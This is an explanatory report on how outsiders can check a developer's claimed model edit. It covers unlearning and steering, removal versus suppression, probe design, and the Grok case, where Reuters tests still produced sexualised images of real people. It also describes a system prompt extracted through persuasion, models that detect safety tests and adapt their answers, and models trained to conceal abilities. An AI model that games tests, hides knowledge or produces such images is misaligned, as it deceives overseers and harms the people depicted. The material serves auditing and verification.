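# How outsiders can verify that a developer actually applied a claimed model edit

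## What a developer claims when it says it has edited a model

A model edit is a change to an AI model intended to remove, suppress or replace one behaviour or piece of knowledge while leaving the rest of the model alone. Companies announce edits after a chatbot has given dangerous instructions, repeated somebody's private data or picked up an embarrassing habit. X's announced limits on its chatbot Grok are one example. People outside the company can usually talk to the chatbot but cannot see the model behind it, so they have to take the company's word for most of what it says it did. Checking such statements is part of what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls an audit, in which independent experts with secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims.

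A developer that says "we fixed it" may have trained the model further, added a sentence to a hidden text file, or installed a filter that deletes certain answers. All three may look the same to a user.

### What actually answers the user

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, determine the probabilities. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment.

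Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of a token's probability, its log probability. A probability of one half has a natural logarithm of about −0.7, one in ten thousand about −9.2, and one in a million about −13.8. Logarithms add up where probabilities multiply, so a whole passage can have a single score. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, who study deleted training records, average over the passage and reverse the sign:

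$$L(\theta; z) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(z_t \mid c_t)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, z for a passage of T tokens, and c_t for the text before token t. A lower value of this "loss" means the passage is more probable under the model.

Sampled answers can miss an edit's effect that log probabilities would show. Suppose an edit cuts the chance of some harmful opening from one in ten thousand to one in a million. Someone who samples a hundred answers before the edit and a hundred after it will very probably never see that opening, while the log probabilities show the drop immediately. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites this lower variance as a reason to give outside evaluators log probabilities. It also mentions that a company might refuse because outsiders can use them to work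 out details of a model's size and architecture.

Users interact with the served model, which combines the weights with a system prompt, the hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation. The served model often includes filters too. An input filter stops some requests before they reach the underlying model, and an output filter stops some answers before they reach the user.

### Ways to change a behaviour

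Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence for ChatGPT. The model first trains on ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it then writes its own answers, and training makes those that score highly on a set of reward signals more likely. A variant of fine-tuning that takes less compute freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

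Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data, the forget set, had not been part of its training. The direct way is to train a new model on only the remaining data, the retain set, which is very expensive for a large model. Most methods instead alter the existing weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these, including gradient ascent and RMU. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step to raise the model's loss on the forget set. RMU pushes the model's internal signals on the forget set towards a fixed random pattern and keeps its signals on the retain set close to the original ones.

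Targeted weight edits are narrower still. They aim to update specific factual associations with as little effect as possible on other inputs (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026). *AnyEdit++* (2026) describes how the best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, do this. Both start from the hypothesis that certain layers store facts. In such a layer, a particular internal signal (the "key") triggers the recall of a fact, and the method rewrites one matrix so that the same key produces a different result.

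Steering changes a model's activations, its internal signals, while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes a simple version. A developer records the activations at one layer on two sets of prompts, one showing the unwanted behaviour and the other the wanted behaviour. The difference between the average activations for the two sets is a vector v. The software then replaces each activation x at that layer with x + αv, where α sets the strength.

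The remaining options are to rewrite the hidden instructions or to add a filter.

| Kind of edit | Do the weights change? | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes, often throughout the model | Loading the old checkpoint, or more training |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | The original ones stay fixed | Taking the adapter away |
| Machine unlearning | Yes, in most methods | Loading the old checkpoint, or training on the data again |
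| Targeted weight edit | Yes, in one or a few layers | Loading the old checkpoint, or reversing the change to the matrix |
| Steering | No | Setting α to zero |
| Changed instructions | No | Restoring the old text |
| Filter | No | Switching it off |

A developer that has kept the old checkpoint can quickly undo a fine-tuning edit. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, rate steering as instantly removable and fine-tuning as hard to reverse, which is right for someone who has only the altered model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. The company first changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version the next day, and the rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI announced this rollback and used it to fix a problem. A company could use the same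 operation to bring back a behaviour it had promised to remove, about as fast.

### Removal and suppression

Removing a behaviour means that the edited model no longer contains what produced it. Suppressing a behaviour means that it no longer appears in ordinary use, although what produced it is still in the model.

OpenAI's treatment of its models' references to goblins is a harmless case of suppression. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins more often because a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors with creatures in them. The company found the cause and cleaned up its training, but GPT-5.5's training had already started, so it added a hidden instruction to Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes part of it: "Never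 talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". The tendency to mention goblins was still in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for anyone who wanted them back. Users could find the instruction because it was in open-source code, Gizmodo reported, but most hidden instructions are harder to find.

A filter or an instruction can only suppress an output, but even an edit that changes the weights may be suppression rather than removal. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) classify most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression, including many that alter the weights, because these methods make an output less likely without guaranteeing that the model cannot produce it.

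"Removal", as the term is used for training data, is hard to apply to behaviours. A developer can delete a document from a dataset and train again, but no list of documents corresponds to a skill such as designing a toxic molecule, which a model may piece together from many harmless sources. For the same reason, a model can still produce things that resemble data it never saw, such as a phone number after every record of it has been deleted from the training set. So for an edited behaviour there is often no reference model that everyone would accept as a true example of removal.

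The difference sometimes doesn't matter if no ordinary user ever sees the behaviour again. Bogen and colleagues note that suppression may be enough for some legal purposes but not for others, such as complying with a law that requires the deletion of a training record. The difference matters much more when the behaviour is dangerous and somebody has a reason to look for it.

### Five statements in one announcement

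Take an invented case. A company called Larkfield runs a chatbot named Wren. In February a newspaper shows that Wren will write convincing fake fraud alerts in the name of a user's bank. In March Larkfield announces that it has "removed this ability from the model". The announcement contains five statements, each of which could be true or false:

1. Something changed.
2. The change was of the kind that the developer described.
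3. The behaviour is gone and not merely hidden.
4. The edited model is the one that answers users.
5. It still is.

It is easy to show that a model changed, but that is weak evidence that the developer made the claimed edit. Suppose Wren complied with all forty of the newspaper's prompts in February and refuses all forty in March. The edit could explain this, but served models change constantly for unrelated reasons. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, which concern deleted records rather than skills, a routine update that deleted nothing still raised the loss on the records in question. On one dataset, the increase was 13 per cent of the increase caused by retraining without those records; on another, it was 6 per cent.

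Larkfield also implies that it changed the model itself, since it says that the ability has left "the model". But one new sentence in Wren's hidden instructions could produce the same forty refusals. Outsiders do occasionally detect changes to such instructions. After OpenAI's first repair to GPT-4o, the blogger Simon Willison (2025) asked whether anyone had copies of the system prompt from before and after, got them from a person who had persuaded the chatbot to reveal them, and published the differences. He could compare the two versions because the edit was in readable text, which would not have been the case if OpenAI had changed only the weights.

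Whether an edit has removed an ability depends partly on how "removed" is defined. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, the experiment closest to Wren's case tests ToolDelete, a method for making a model lose the use of chosen software tools. Deleting a fifth of the tools lowered the model's score on tasks for those tools from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score with the other tools hardly changed (73.1 before, 73.3 after). The effect is large and well targeted, but Larkfield could not honestly describe an ability that still scores 28.7 as "removed". Xu and colleagues want the tester to set thresholds in advance for what remains of the target ability, for the abilities that should stay and for side effects. Even then, a pass covers only the routes, attack conditions and moments that somebody tested. Without such rules, a company can choose its evidence. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards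 Reliable Forgetting* that providers may present only the favourable checks, and they cite work in which a model passed one unlearning criterion and failed another.

Even if Larkfield's engineers did everything well, the new checkpoint doesn't determine what the public gets. The phone app might run the new version while business customers still get the old one. Wren might also retrieve fake alerts from a document store or saved conversations, which could bring the ability back from outside the weights. Xu and colleagues distinguish model-level claims, about a checkpoint, from system-level claims, about everything that can affect an answer. Larkfield tested a model, but its users understand the claim to cover the whole service.

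A developer's claim can also be true when made and become false later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their systems. These adjustments can undo an edit without anyone intending it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) made targeted weight edits to several models, fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, and counted how many edits still worked. The largest drop they highlight was for a thousand edits made to Llama 2 with a method called AlphaEdit, where the success rate fell from 93 to 50 per cent. Other combinations lost almost nothing. For example, the success rate for a thousand edits made to GPT-J with MEMIT fell only from 99.1 to 98.7 per cent after full fine-tuning. These were edits to single facts in small and by now old models, so the results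 are weak evidence of how long Wren's edit would last, but they are a good reason to repeat the test after every update.

### Who can see what

Gulati and Wunder distinguish three levels of access, each of which includes the one before. At the first level, an evaluator has only the current model's outputs, or its losses if the developer provides them. With two-checkpoint access, the evaluator can also query or measure the model from before the edit. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients.

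Users, journalists and most outside researchers can see only the current model's outputs, and a chat window does not show them its log probabilities. The newspaper that exposed Wren is slightly better off because it kept the February answers, but it cannot put new questions to the February model. If it thinks of a better test in April, it will have no February result to compare with. Gulati and Wunder expect the model's owner, and perhaps a regulator, to have both checkpoints, but they do not expect an ordinary customer to have them.

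Sources disagree about how much access regulators have. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes them as having partial ("grey-box") or full ("white-box") access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats a regulator who arrives after an incident as the standard example of someone who can see only inputs and outputs. Both can be right, because the first describes a regulator carrying out a compliance check and the second describes one who still needs the company's cooperation. It therefore makes sense to judge a checker by the access they have in a particular case, not by their job title.

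Vadlamani and colleagues place contracted auditors in between, with grey-box access, but Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside evaluators could often only query the model, and for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

"Grey-box" has two meanings, which lead to different evidence about a claimed edit. Charnock and colleagues use it for a limited view into the model, such as log probabilities or some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses it for the records of the service: the system prompts in force, the logs, and the traces of what the software did. An auditor with the first kind of access could learn a lot about whether Wren's ability is gone but almost nothing about which version of Wren customers are using. Service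 records help with the second question, but they come from Larkfield. The two checkpoints also come from Larkfield, so an auditor who receives them in April has to trust that the one marked "February" is genuine, unless Larkfield published a commitment in February, which is a short value that fixes a secret file so that nobody can swap it later.

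## Testing the behaviour from outside, before and after

The simplest check on an announced edit needs no cooperation from the developer. A tester sends the model the same set of requests, called behavioural probes, before the edit and again afterwards, and counts how often the behaviour appears each time. Anyone with an account can do this, and reporters were testing X's limits on Grok within two days of the announcement.

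### Designing the test

To test Larkfield's claim properly, the newspaper in the Wren case first needs a written rule for what counts as a fake fraud alert. The rule could cover any message that poses as a named bank, claims that an account is in danger and tells the reader to follow a link or ring a number, but exclude general explanations of how such frauds work. Without a rule, the newspaper could count a half-finished alert in February but not a similar one in March. The rule also needs a category for answers that are neither fake alerts nor refusals. Otherwise, the newspaper could count error messages from an overloaded server as refusals and wrongly conclude that the edit had worked.

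If the newspaper printed the forty prompts from February, they are a poor basis for the new test, because Larkfield can read them too. The newspaper should write several versions of each request, in different words, in another language, inside a longer task, or spread over a few messages. It also needs control probes, which are requests whose answers the edit should not change. For example, Wren should still help a bank write a genuine notice to its customers. If it now refuses, Larkfield has probably blocked the whole subject. Another control is a harmful request that Larkfield never mentioned, such as one for help breaking into a car. If refusals of those requests rose just as much, a general update would explain the result as well as the claimed edit does.

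Outsiders usually hear about an edit when the developer announces it, and by then the old version may be gone. A newspaper or regulator that expects to check such claims has to run its probes routinely and keep the full answers, along with the date, product, account type and any settings. It should run each probe several times, because a model's output is partly random. If a prompt produces a fake alert 30 per cent of the time, a single try will miss it 70 per cent of the time, while ten tries will all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time.

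After the edit, the tester sends the same probes through every product that uses the model, including the phone app, the website and the version for business customers. Someone who doesn't know which answers are old and which are new then scores them all in shuffled order. A second scorer helps, because frequent disagreement between the two means the scoring rule is too vague. The published result should give the counts for each product and each type of probe, with a margin of error.

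### The limits on Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it through its own website and app or on Musk's social network X, where it also has a public account that replies to posts. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit images on the platform. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

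X restricted the feature to paying users around 9 January and announced further limits on 14 January. According to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), X wrote that it had taken measures to stop "the Grok account" from altering pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or similarly revealing clothes. The article's headline is much broader than this claim about one account, which readers could easily take as a promise about Grok as a whole.

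Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok by uploading fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, telling it that the people in them had not consented, and asking for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Reuters published the results on 3 February 2026 in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the details. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced such images in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45, the reporter had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the purpose was to degrade them. These counts cover only attempts that produced images, so they don't show whether a warning made a refusal more likely. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts.

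Over the same period, Grok's public account had largely stopped producing such pictures, so someone who had tested only that account would have concluded that X's measures worked. The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which all refused every time. This comparison shows that refusing the requests was technically feasible, but it doesn't show what had changed in Grok.

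Of the 24 attempts that did not produce a sexualised image, only seven ended with a message calling the request inappropriate. In others, Grok gave no answer, showed a generic error, or drew a different person who seemed to be AI-generated. Reuters could not always establish why an attempt had failed, so some of the 24 may have failed for reasons unrelated to X's new limits.

Other outsiders found the same gap between products. The non-profit AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January, and an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Desmarais in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. The group also found that the restrictions did not hold on Grok's own website or in its image and video tool, Grok Imagine. These conversations were real use rather than staged tests, but the sample doesn't count the requests Grok refused,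 so it can't give a failure rate. When Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, tried a prompt on 20 January, Grok declined, saying that users could not "reliably generate naked or half-naked images" at the moment. That reply is poor evidence about the restrictions, because a chatbot generates descriptions of its own restrictions in the same way as the rest of its output.

X and xAI did not tell Reuters what, if anything, they had changed between the two rounds. In March, the companies' lawyers told Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse and was suing them, that stringent safeguards had restricted images of real people in revealing clothing worldwide since "at least 20 January". They said the safeguards covered the public account, Grok.com and the version of Grok inside X. Reuters ran one round before 20 January and one after. In the second round, a week after the safeguards were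 supposedly in place, the chatbot still produced sexualised images in two thirds of the reporters' attempts.

The lawyers also mentioned input filters that reject certain types of request, including requests for sexual images of children. Such filters can only suppress a behaviour, and outsiders need tests for hidden knowledge to tell whether it has been suppressed or removed.

### What a court and the regulators established

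In the same letter, dated 6 March, the lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted non-consensual intimate images of real people. Three days later, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had agreed.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 26 March that this gave reasonable grounds to doubt the measures. It noticed two further problems in the companies' account. They said it was impossible to generate child abuse images but also argued that nobody could guarantee full compliance, and their list of protected products left out the standalone app. The court banned xAI from generating undressing images of people in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing child sexual abuse images there. It set penalties of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million for each of the three companies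 in the case. It also ordered them to confirm in writing that they had complied and explain how, which gives outsiders another statement from the developer to check.

This was an interim ruling on whether there was good reason for doubt, and the court did not estimate how often Grok failed. It didn't need to, because a single video is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. Testing a claim that something has become rare would require counting how often it still happens.

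Regulators have established less. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). An official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*). Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) still treated the outcome as open on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle also found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law mentioned Grok. Those reports could have given outsiders some record of what Grok did before the limits.

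Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation of X on 12 January. The law covers images that users share with each other on X. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the law generally does not cover images that a chatbot creates for one user without searching the internet, so it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The UK's privacy regulator opened a separate case covering both X and xAI.

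On 14 October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open, with no provisional finding against the company. Ofcom had found a separate fault in X's age gate, which in certain circumstances let accounts see pornography without proof of their owner's age. X changed its systems immediately, and Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content. Nine months after X's announcement, Ofcom had published no finding on whether the limits on Grok worked. Any single test would also leave open whether the limits stay in place. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) reports that in July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok.

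### Did Grok improve between the two rounds?

Grok complied in 82 per cent of attempts in the first Reuters round and 67 per cent in the second, which looks like an improvement. Reuters published the counts without a statistical test, so the calculations below are not the agency's. The usual test for two proportions divides the difference by the amount that chance alone would typically produce. With 74 successes in 98 attempts overall, the pooled rate is 0.755, and

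$$z = \frac{0.818 - 0.674}{\sqrt{0.755 \times 0.245 \times \left(\frac{1}{55} + \frac{1}{43}\right)}} \approx 1.64$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that if nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would turn up about one time in ten. The conventional threshold is less than one in twenty, so the two rounds do not show a real decline. They don't rule one out either, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 32. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of the observed size, the reporters would have needed about 143 prompts in each round.

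Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the attempts as independent. Nine people made the 55 attempts, about six each, and some were follow-ups in the same conversation. A chatbot that has agreed to one request about a photograph may well agree to the next. If answers to the same reporter had a correlation of 0.2, the 55 attempts would carry about as much information as 27 independent ones.

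The prompts also differed between the rounds, so the second batch may have been harder or easier. Reusing the first batch would have avoided this and made the test more sensitive. Suppose the reporters had sent the same 55 prompts again, and that ten had changed from an image to a refusal and two the other way. The total would have fallen from 45 to 37, about the same drop in percentage points as the real one. But the tester could ignore the 43 prompts that gave the same result twice and look only at the twelve that changed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4 per cent of the time.

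Both rounds took place after X announced the limits on 14 January, so neither could measure their effect. To measure it, someone would have needed to send the same prompts in the first days of January.

### How much a clean result shows

Now suppose a tester sends many probes and the behaviour never appears. If the true failure rate is p and the probes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of such a clean run is

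$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It bounds the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence.

| Independent probes | Upper bound if the behaviour never appears | Upper bound if it appears once |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

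Wren's forty refusals in March are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 7 per cent. Three hundred clean probes lower the bound to about 1 per cent, which may be acceptable for a chatbot that mentions goblins too often but would be bad for Grok. If users had made 3 million requests for sexualised images in those eleven days, a 1 per cent failure rate would still have produced 30,000 pictures. Showing that a behaviour occurs less than once in ten thousand requests takes about 30,000 clean probes, though a developer willing to share log probabilities could save much of that work.

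The bound applies only to requests like those tested, so a test of 300 polite English requests covers only polite English requests. People who want the forbidden output try again, change the wording and share whatever works. If the failure rate is 1 per cent per try and tries are independent, someone who makes 70 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Reporting the failure rate for each type of wording is useful because a low average can hide one type that works half the time.

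### Fixes that fit the test

When Offlimits told the companies' lawyers that Grok still produced the images, they asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the output. The request was reasonable, because engineers can't easily fix a fault they can't reproduce. Offlimits sent examples. The companies later told the court that they had repeated the prompts and that the version of Grok inside X refused them. The Amsterdam District Court found that this was not enough to dispel the doubt. A developer can make a model refuse particular prompts while it still complies with slightly different ones, and the companies repeated the prompts in only one product.

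A tester can give the developer some of the probes and still keep a valid test by splitting them at random beforehand. Suppose the model fails 160 of 200 probes, and the tester discloses half of the 200 and keeps the rest secret. If the repaired model fails 2 of the disclosed hundred and 60 of the secret hundred, the developer has mostly fixed the disclosed probes. If it fails about 2 of each, the fix is general, at least for requests of this kind. The tester can also publish a commitment to the full list in advance, to show later that nobody picked the secret probes after seeing the answers.

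Even secret probes can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, because it may then give the answers that evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would in daily use. OpenAI says that its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

A model may recognise a test without changing its answer, and a one-line request to change a photograph looks much more like ordinary use than a staged scenario for an AI agent does. But recognition is a particular problem for before-and-after tests. If the edited model is also newer and better at spotting tests, some of the apparent improvement may come from that, and real users would not benefit from it. Writing probes in the style of real requests reduces this risk. Some of the Reuters prompts told elaborate stories about a colleague's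 childhood abuse, and were probably easier to recognise as tests than a plain request would have been.

The company may also recognise the tester. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital regulation, lists Ofcom's 17 February announcement of a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), last updated in August 2026, says that researchers would carry out the audit in February and March, using accounts and devices managed by Ofcom. X therefore knew roughly when to expect them. A company that can identify a tester's accounts could treat them differently from everyone else's, although Ofcom has not reported that X did so. For separate research on several platforms from summer 2026, Ofcom plans to use accounts "not attributable to Ofcom" where necessary.

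Probes therefore work best when testers send them unannounced, at irregular intervals and through ordinary accounts. The accounts should also vary in type and location. Offlimits used both free and paid accounts, and X's January changes included extra restrictions in countries it did not name, so a test from London might not predict what a user in another country gets. Repeating the probes after every update can also catch the behaviour returning, though statistical methods can detect that a service has changed with less effort.

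Outsiders cannot test some behaviours because the test itself would be a crime. Reuters did not ask Grok for full nudity. The companies in the Dutch case said they had not tried prompts specifying a child's age because the law forbids it, and the court remarked that this was inconsistent with their certainty that such images were impossible. Ofcom notes that possessing a sexual image of a child is illegal in Britain even if a computer made it, so a tester whose probe succeeded would possess an illegal image. Testers can only try similar requests that are lawful, and refusals of those are only indirect evidence of how the model handles the worst ones.

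## Testing whether the behaviour was removed or only hidden

Suppose Wren refuses every fraud-alert prompt that the newspaper can devise. It may have lost the ability to write such alerts, or it may have kept the ability and learned to decline. Similarly, if an edited model names the wrong chemical, the edit may have erased its knowledge of the right one or only trained it to give a different answer.

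*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) shows that ordinary questions help little in telling whether a fact was removed or only hidden. Kaleem used small language models with controlled contents, and invented 156 people, each with a birth city. A "suppressed" version of each model learned the cities of 108 people, then went through unlearning for 48 of them with its lower layers frozen, so the facts were certain to remain there. An "absent" version never saw those 48 facts.

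Researchers usually report such comparisons as an AUC (or AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen item from one group scores higher than one from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance, and values near 0 or 1 mean it separates the groups almost perfectly. Kaleem's questions about the 48 people separated the suppressed versions from the absent ones with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.58, even when reworded. Measurements that used more than the answers reached 0.65 to 1.00.

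*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the difference. The last part of the network, which turns internal signals into words, can stop responding to information that earlier layers still encode. An auditor with two-checkpoint or white-box access can look for this remaining information, but first needs to know what the measurements would look like if the edit had removed it.

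### A retrained model as the reference

When a developer says that it has deleted training records, the natural comparison is a model trained in the same way without them. Gulati and Wunder use this "exact retraining" to check the audit before they judge methods that need less computation. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 passages of text and chose 200 of them as the forget set. For the reference, they fine-tuned fresh copies of the base models on only the other 800.

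Their membership score for a passage z uses the loss L defined earlier:

$$s(z;\theta) = \frac{L(\theta; z)}{L(\theta_0; z)}$$

Here θ₀ is the base model before any fine-tuning. Dividing by its loss adjusts for some passages being easier to predict than others. A low score means that fine-tuning made the passage much more probable, which suggests that the model trained on it. The auditor computes the score for the deleted passages and for a comparison group that was not used in fine-tuning. An AUC near 0.5 means that the score does not distinguish the two groups, and people often interpret this as successful deletion.

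That reading is right only if the comparison group behaves as the deleted passages would after a correct deletion. Gulati and Wunder checked this on the retrained models, which had been fine-tuned without the forget set. With scientific abstracts, the AUC was about 0.47 for both models, as it should be. With passages from books, it was 0.257 for Qwen and 0.122 for Llama, so the test rejected a deletion that was correct by construction.

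This probably happened because the two groups came from different books. The base models' original training probably included the books in the forget and retain sets, but not those in the comparison group. Fine-tuning on the 800 retained passages may then have made other passages from the same pool easier to predict. When Gulati and Wunder used 300 spare passages from that pool as the comparison group, the AUC for Qwen moved from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the problem, and only for Qwen, so the result supports the explanation only for that model.

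They therefore accept a comparison group only if the retrained models score between 0.45 and 0.55 on average. Even with a good comparison group, an AUC near 0.5 is not enough, because a badly damaged model finds every passage improbable. The second measurement, the targeted shift fraction, detects this:

$$\mathrm{TSF}(P) = \frac{L(\theta_{\text{un}}; P) - L(\theta_{\text{ft}}; P)}{L(\theta_{\text{rt}}; D_f) - L(\theta_{\text{ft}}; D_f)}$$

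P is either the forget set D_f or the retain set. The subscripts mark the fine-tuned model before deletion (ft), the model after it (un) and the retrained reference (rt). A value of 1 on the forget set means the method raised the loss by as much as retraining did. A value of 0 on the retain set means the method did not change the loss on the other records.

Suppose retraining raises the loss on the forget set from 2.0 to 2.5. A method that uses less compute raises it to 2.3, and also raises the loss on the retain set from 2.0 to 2.05. Its shift is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 on the forget set and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 on the retain set. The audit also limits the rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. Here, perplexity on the retain set rises by about 5 per cent.

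| Measurement | Needed for a pass |
|---|---|
| AUC between forget set and comparison group | Between 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Targeted shift on the forget set | At least 0.50 |
| Targeted shift on the retain set | At most 0.20 in either direction |
| Perplexity on the retain set and on held-out text | Up by at most 10 per cent |

A method passes only if each of three training runs produces a single checkpoint that meets all four conditions. Averages could hide failures. For example, one setting met the shift and perplexity limits on average, but only one of its three checkpoints met both.

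On the scientific abstracts with Llama, the retrained models passed every test in all three runs, but none of the tested settings of three approximate unlearning methods did. One method combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Four of its seven settings produced an average AUC near 0.5, but perplexity on the retained passages rose by a factor of between 13 and 49 million. An auditor who checked only the membership score would have passed models that could barely predict text.

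These results cover small models, fine-tuning with adapters, and the settings that Gulati and Wunder tried. They fixed the thresholds before the main runs as engineering choices, so a shift of 0.48 is not meaningfully worse than one of 0.52. A model that scores like the retrained one may also still differ from it internally. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. Of the models that still worked well, 78 per cent had moved closer to the retrained model's scores, but 94 per cent had moved farther from it in their activations.

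### Reading hidden knowledge from activations

Police examiners sometimes use a Concealed Information Test, in which they show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts this to AI models. The auditor presents a multiple-choice question and records the activation x at the last token of each option. Using questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, the auditor then computes an average difference:

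$$w = \operatorname{mean}\left(x_{\text{correct}} - \bar{x}_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

For a new question, the test picks the option whose activation lies furthest along the direction w. In one of Dingeto's models, a direction found from ten known questions worked about as well as one found from 160.

Dingeto told eight models to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The test still picked out the hidden answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for questions whose answers the models did not know and 0.25 for guessing. It also worked on two models that other researchers had built to hide their abilities, with accuracies of 0.93 and 0.90. By contrast, accuracy on Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.85 to 0.39 after Dingeto applied RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal signals on the forget set. Accuracy for unknown questions was 0.35, so little of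 the knowledge remained readable. As a side effect, a run that targeted only cybersecurity also lowered accuracy on biology questions from 0.91 to 0.68.

The test needs a list of candidate answers, so it suits facts better than open-ended skills. An auditor who has no answer key also needs the checkpoint from before the edit to detect concealment. The test can fail if the model was trained to evade it.

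Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, use both checkpoints to estimate how much information an edit removed. They feed the same passages to the old and new models and record the activations, B from the old model and U from the new one. They then ask how much these reveal about a yes-or-no fact Y, which in their experiments is whether a passage belongs to the forget set. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The information in the old model splits into two parts:

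$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{unlearned}} + I_{\text{residual}}$$

The unlearned part can be read only from the old model, while the residual part can be read from both models. To estimate the residual part, Goel and colleagues train a simple classifier on each model's activations, push the two classifiers to make the same predictions, and measure how well they still predict Y.

On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept 0.41 bits of residual information in its activations after gradient ascent and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 after exact retraining. Output-based scores could rank methods in the opposite order. On a Gemma model, the usual score was much lower for RMU than for NPO, a method that trains the model to treat the forgotten answers as bad ones (0.56 against 0.73, where higher is better), even though RMU left less information in the activations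 (0.07 bits against 0.23). The forgotten material was also easier to recover from models with more residual information, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.71.

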